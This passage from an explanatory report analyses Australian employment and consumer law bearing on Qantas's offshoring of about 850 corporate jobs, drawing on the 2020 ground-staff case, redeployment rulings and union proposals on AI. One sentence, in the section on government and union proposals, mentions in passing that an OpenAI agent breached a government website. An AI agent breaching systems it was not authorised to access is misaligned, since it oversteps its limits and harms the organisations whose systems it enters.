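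The High Court decided only that the Commission was allowed to consider whether redeployment would have been reasonable. The judges said they didn't need to decide whether the finding that it would have been was correct, and they didn't decide whether the dismissals were unfair. Some summaries overstate the ruling. Graham, for example, says in *Digging Deeper into Redeployment* that the court upheld the finding. The miners lost their jobs in June 2020 and were still arguing about a preliminary question in August 2025, so a similar challenge by Qantas staff at Mascot could also take years.

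The case probably would not support an argument that Qantas should have kept its clerks on the work it gave Accenture. The miners wanted other work that contractors were already doing on the same site, under contracts that let the mining company call for workers as needed. The company had no policy of preferring contractors and produced little evidence that they were cheaper. Qantas has a multi-year contract and a deliberate strategy, and can presumably show a large difference in cost. The judges listed contract terms and business choices among the circumstances the Commission can consider, and most of those circumstances would favour Qantas.

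Steward also thought that redeploying one person at the expense of another's job would be "a very grave step", and that cases like the miners' would be rare. James Edelman, who also wrote separately, limited the Commission more than the main judgment did. He thought an employer's policy on using contractors could be part of the business that the Commission has to accept.

The ruling could help redundant employees more where temporary workers are doing suitable work elsewhere in the Qantas group, which has many more places to redeploy people than a single coal mine. Suppose an agency worker at Jetstar processes supplier payments on a monthly contract. Before the ruling, Qantas might have answered that Jetstar had no vacancy. The Commission can now ask whether it would have been reasonable to let that contract end and give the work to a redundant clerk from Mascot.

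Better-paid jobs are less likely to count as reasonable redeployment. The software developer in the Project Atlas case earned about A$131,000 and wanted a vacant post that paid at least A$150,000. The Commission treated the difference as evidence that the post needed more skill, and accepted that the company didn't have to move her into it. That could be a problem for Qantas staff who hope to move to the Adelaide technology centre, where the jobs are likely to be more specialised than many of those at Mascot.

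### Why Qantas lost the ground-staff case

In August 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most air travel, Qantas said it would consider outsourcing ramp work, baggage handling and aircraft cleaning at 11 Australian airports, the Australian Services Union told its members. The Transport Workers' Union (TWU), which represented the ground staff, bid to keep the work in-house, but Qantas rejected its bid. On 30 November the airline announced that outside companies would take over at ten airports, according to *Don't wing your outsourcing decisions* (Wyatt and Hamer, 2023). Nearly 1,700 people lost their jobs. The TWU went to the Federal Court in early December, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth.

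Qantas expected to save about A$100 million a year, and nobody seriously doubted that it needed the money. The TWU argued that Qantas also wanted to prevent the ground staff from striking. They couldn't legally strike in 2020, but many would be able to during pay negotiations the following year if they still had their jobs. The Fair Work Act forbids an employer from acting against employees to prevent them from exercising a workplace right.

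The Act also puts the burden of proof on the employer. Once employees allege an unlawful reason, a court presumes that it was one of the employer's reasons unless the employer proves otherwise. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Transport Workers’ Union of Australia v Qantas Airways Limited* (2021), Justice Michael Lee wasn't persuaded by Qantas's evidence that avoiding strikes and bargaining had played no substantial part in its decision. He therefore found that the airline had failed to disprove an unlawful reason, which is a little different from finding positive proof of one.

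Qantas then argued that it couldn't have prevented workers from exercising a right they didn't yet have. All the judges of the High Court of Australia rejected this in *Qantas Airways Limited & Anor v Transport Workers Union of Australia* (2023). The ban also covers rights that people will be able to use in future.

An honest business case doesn't protect a company that also has an unlawful reason for the same decision. Lee accepted that Qantas had "commercial imperatives", so Stacklaw's *Qantas acted illegally in sacking 1700 ground crew and outsourcing their jobs* goes too far in saying the crucial finding was that efficiency was not the airline's real reason. But Stacklaw is right that the ruling doesn't stop companies from outsourcing to become more efficient, and Wyatt and Hamer reached the same view.

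Qantas paid A$120 million in compensation and was fined A$90 million in August 2025, as Novaknown noted. The compensation averages about A$71,000 per person and would probably have been higher, but Lee concluded that Qantas would have lawfully outsourced the work about a year later. He also refused to give the workers their jobs back. The fine was about three-quarters of the maximum, and Lee ordered Qantas to pay A$50 million of it to the TWU.

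The total of A$210 million is roughly two years of the savings Qantas expected from the outsourcing, which had been in place for more than four years by the time of the fine. If the actual savings were close to the forecast, the airline may have saved more than it had to pay for breaking the law, though that leaves out its legal costs and the harm to its reputation.

The two outsourcing decisions look similar, but the suspected motives have a very different legal status.

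| | Ground staff, 2020 | Corporate staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Nearly 1,700 | About 850 |
| New location | The same airports | Mostly India |
| When Qantas told staff | Three months before its final decision | After it signed the contract |
| Suspected hidden motive | Avoiding strikes and bargaining | Cheaper labour |
| Is that motive unlawful? | Yes | Not normally |

Qantas gave staff more warning in 2020 than in 2026, but it still lost the court case that followed. The extra notice didn't help because its mistake was not about consultation.

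To bring a similar case now, the ASU would need to allege that Qantas acted for a prohibited reason, such as wanting to get rid of union members before the next pay negotiations. Under the High Court's ruling, it wouldn't matter that those negotiations were still some way off. Early coverage of the Accenture deal contains no evidence of that motive, and the union hasn't publicly alleged it. Alleging only that Qantas exaggerated the role of AI wouldn't be enough, because that isn't a prohibited reason.

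Replacing workers with cheaper labour could be unlawful if the employer did it because the workers were entitled to benefits under a workplace agreement. In 2001 the ASU won a case under an earlier law with similar wording against the City of Greater Dandenong, a Melbourne council that had outsourced home care to a company that paid less than the council's agreement required. A court might therefore find it unlawful to cut jobs because an agreement makes those workers too expensive, but lawful to cut them to spend less on finance. Such a case would be hard to win, because the difference is subtle and the High Court has since given more weight to managers' believable evidence about their own reasons.

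If the ASU found grounds to sue, though, the burden of proof would be reversed, and Qantas would have to prove its reasons for the cuts. Hudson or whoever made the decision would probably have to give evidence, and the union's lawyers could ask for the business case behind Project iQ. Even a case that wasn't about AI could therefore reveal figures showing how much AI mattered.

### Could a misleading explanation break the law?

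The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct "in trade or commerce", whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone. Hudson's email may not be covered, because it went to Qantas's own staff. In 1990 the High Court held that a building foreman's misleading safety instruction to a worker was not "in trade or commerce" because it was internal to the business. The public statement that Qantas released on the same day as the email would be easier to challenge.

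A claimant would also have to show that Qantas told people something untrue. Qantas never said that AI had already replaced the 850. A court can consider the overall impression as well as the literal words, and a reader might have thought AI was the main cause. But that argument would be hard to win because Qantas said plainly where the work was going.

The prediction that AI will transform the work later is slightly easier to challenge. A company needs reasonable grounds for a prediction, and in court it has to produce some evidence of them. If Qantas had no plan, budget or trial for automating the work, its prediction could be misleading even if Hudson believed it. A contract that commits Accenture to introduce the software would probably be enough to defend the prediction. If the prediction turned out wrong, that alone wouldn't prove it was misleading, because reasonable forecasts often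 fail.

Staff would then struggle to show that they had lost money because of the statement, since the deal would have ended their jobs even if Qantas had never mentioned AI.

Qantas has broken consumer law before. In 2024 it agreed to pay a A$100 million penalty, and about A$20 million to customers, for selling tickets to flights it had already decided to cancel. That case was much simpler because the regulator could compare the date of each cancellation with the date of each sale. There is no such record of the main reason for a decision. Passengers also probably don't care who pays the airline's catering bills when they decide whether to buy a ticket.

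The Corporations Act separately protects investors by banning misleading conduct relating to shares. A shareholder who sued would have to show that Qantas's explanation was misleading and caused a loss. To prove the more serious offence of making a false statement to influence the market, a prosecutor would have to show that the statement was likely to affect trading or the share price, and that Qantas knew it was false, should have known or didn't care.

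The amounts involved make that unlikely. In the worked example of offshoring first, automation saved about A$21 million a year, or about 1% of Qantas's underlying profit for 2025-26. An investor who thought the savings would come from AI when they came from lower wages would still have the right total. The risk would be higher if Qantas gave investors a large savings target for AI without any basis for it. It has given them no figure, which is legally quite safe. A company like WiseTech, which publishes productivity figures for its AI, has more claims to defend.

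The August assurance to the ASU may be a bigger legal problem than the talk of AI. The Fair Work Act forbids an employer from knowingly or recklessly misleading people about their workplace rights. If a manager told the union there was no plan to offshore jobs while working on such a plan, the statement was false. But it may not have broken this rule, because where Qantas intends to put its finance team isn't obviously a workplace right.

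### What the government and unions propose

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has not promised any action over the Qantas cuts. Reporters asked him about them while he was presenting the government's response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website. He said AI was both an opportunity and an economic issue, but didn't mention offshoring or redundancy law. A government spokesperson told Jose and Chen that workers should see the benefits of new technology and that employers should invest in teaching them to use AI.

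That advice doesn't fit the Qantas case very well. A clerk who learns to use AI may become more productive, but would still cost more than a clerk in India who has learned the same thing. Barbara Pocock of the Greens wants the government to do more, and said the changes AI is bringing were "no excuse to let it run rampant".

A parliamentary committee and the ACTU had already proposed stronger rules. In February 2025 the House of Representatives committee recommended requiring employers to consult workers before, during and after introducing new technology. That July the ACTU called for compulsory "AI implementation agreements", which would require employers to agree with staff on job security, training and the use of staff data before bringing in AI. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

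Employer groups opposed the ACTU's plan, arguing that companies already have to consult about major change and that another layer of negotiation would slow investment and hold back productivity. The objection has some merit. A rule that covered every new AI tool would apply to an assistant that drafts emails as well as to a system that replaces a department, and Qantas would be negotiating constantly. It also isn't clear what should happen if the two sides can't agree, since blocking the employer would give the union a veto and letting it go ahead would mean that agreement wasn't really compulsory.

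A rule about AI might also not have helped the 850 workers, because Qantas is first moving their work to Accenture, which requires no new AI. By the time Accenture introduces the software, the people whose jobs it changes will mostly be in India, outside the reach of Australian workplace law. An employer could avoid the rule by offshoring a team before automating its work.

Earlier consultation on large redundancies, whatever their cause, would help more. In the European Union, employers who are "contemplating" collective redundancies have to consult workers' representatives and try to reach an agreement. Under a rule like that, Qantas would probably have had to start talking to the ASU by August, when it was already in talks with Accenture. The union could then have proposed keeping the procurement team in Sydney, or asked Accenture to do more of the work in Australia, before anyone signed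 a contract.

Employers have reasonable objections to that too. A company may not want to reveal its plans while it is still negotiating a price, and staff can spend months worrying about a deal that never happens. But the Accenture talks leaked, so Mascot staff worried for three months without having any influence over the deal.
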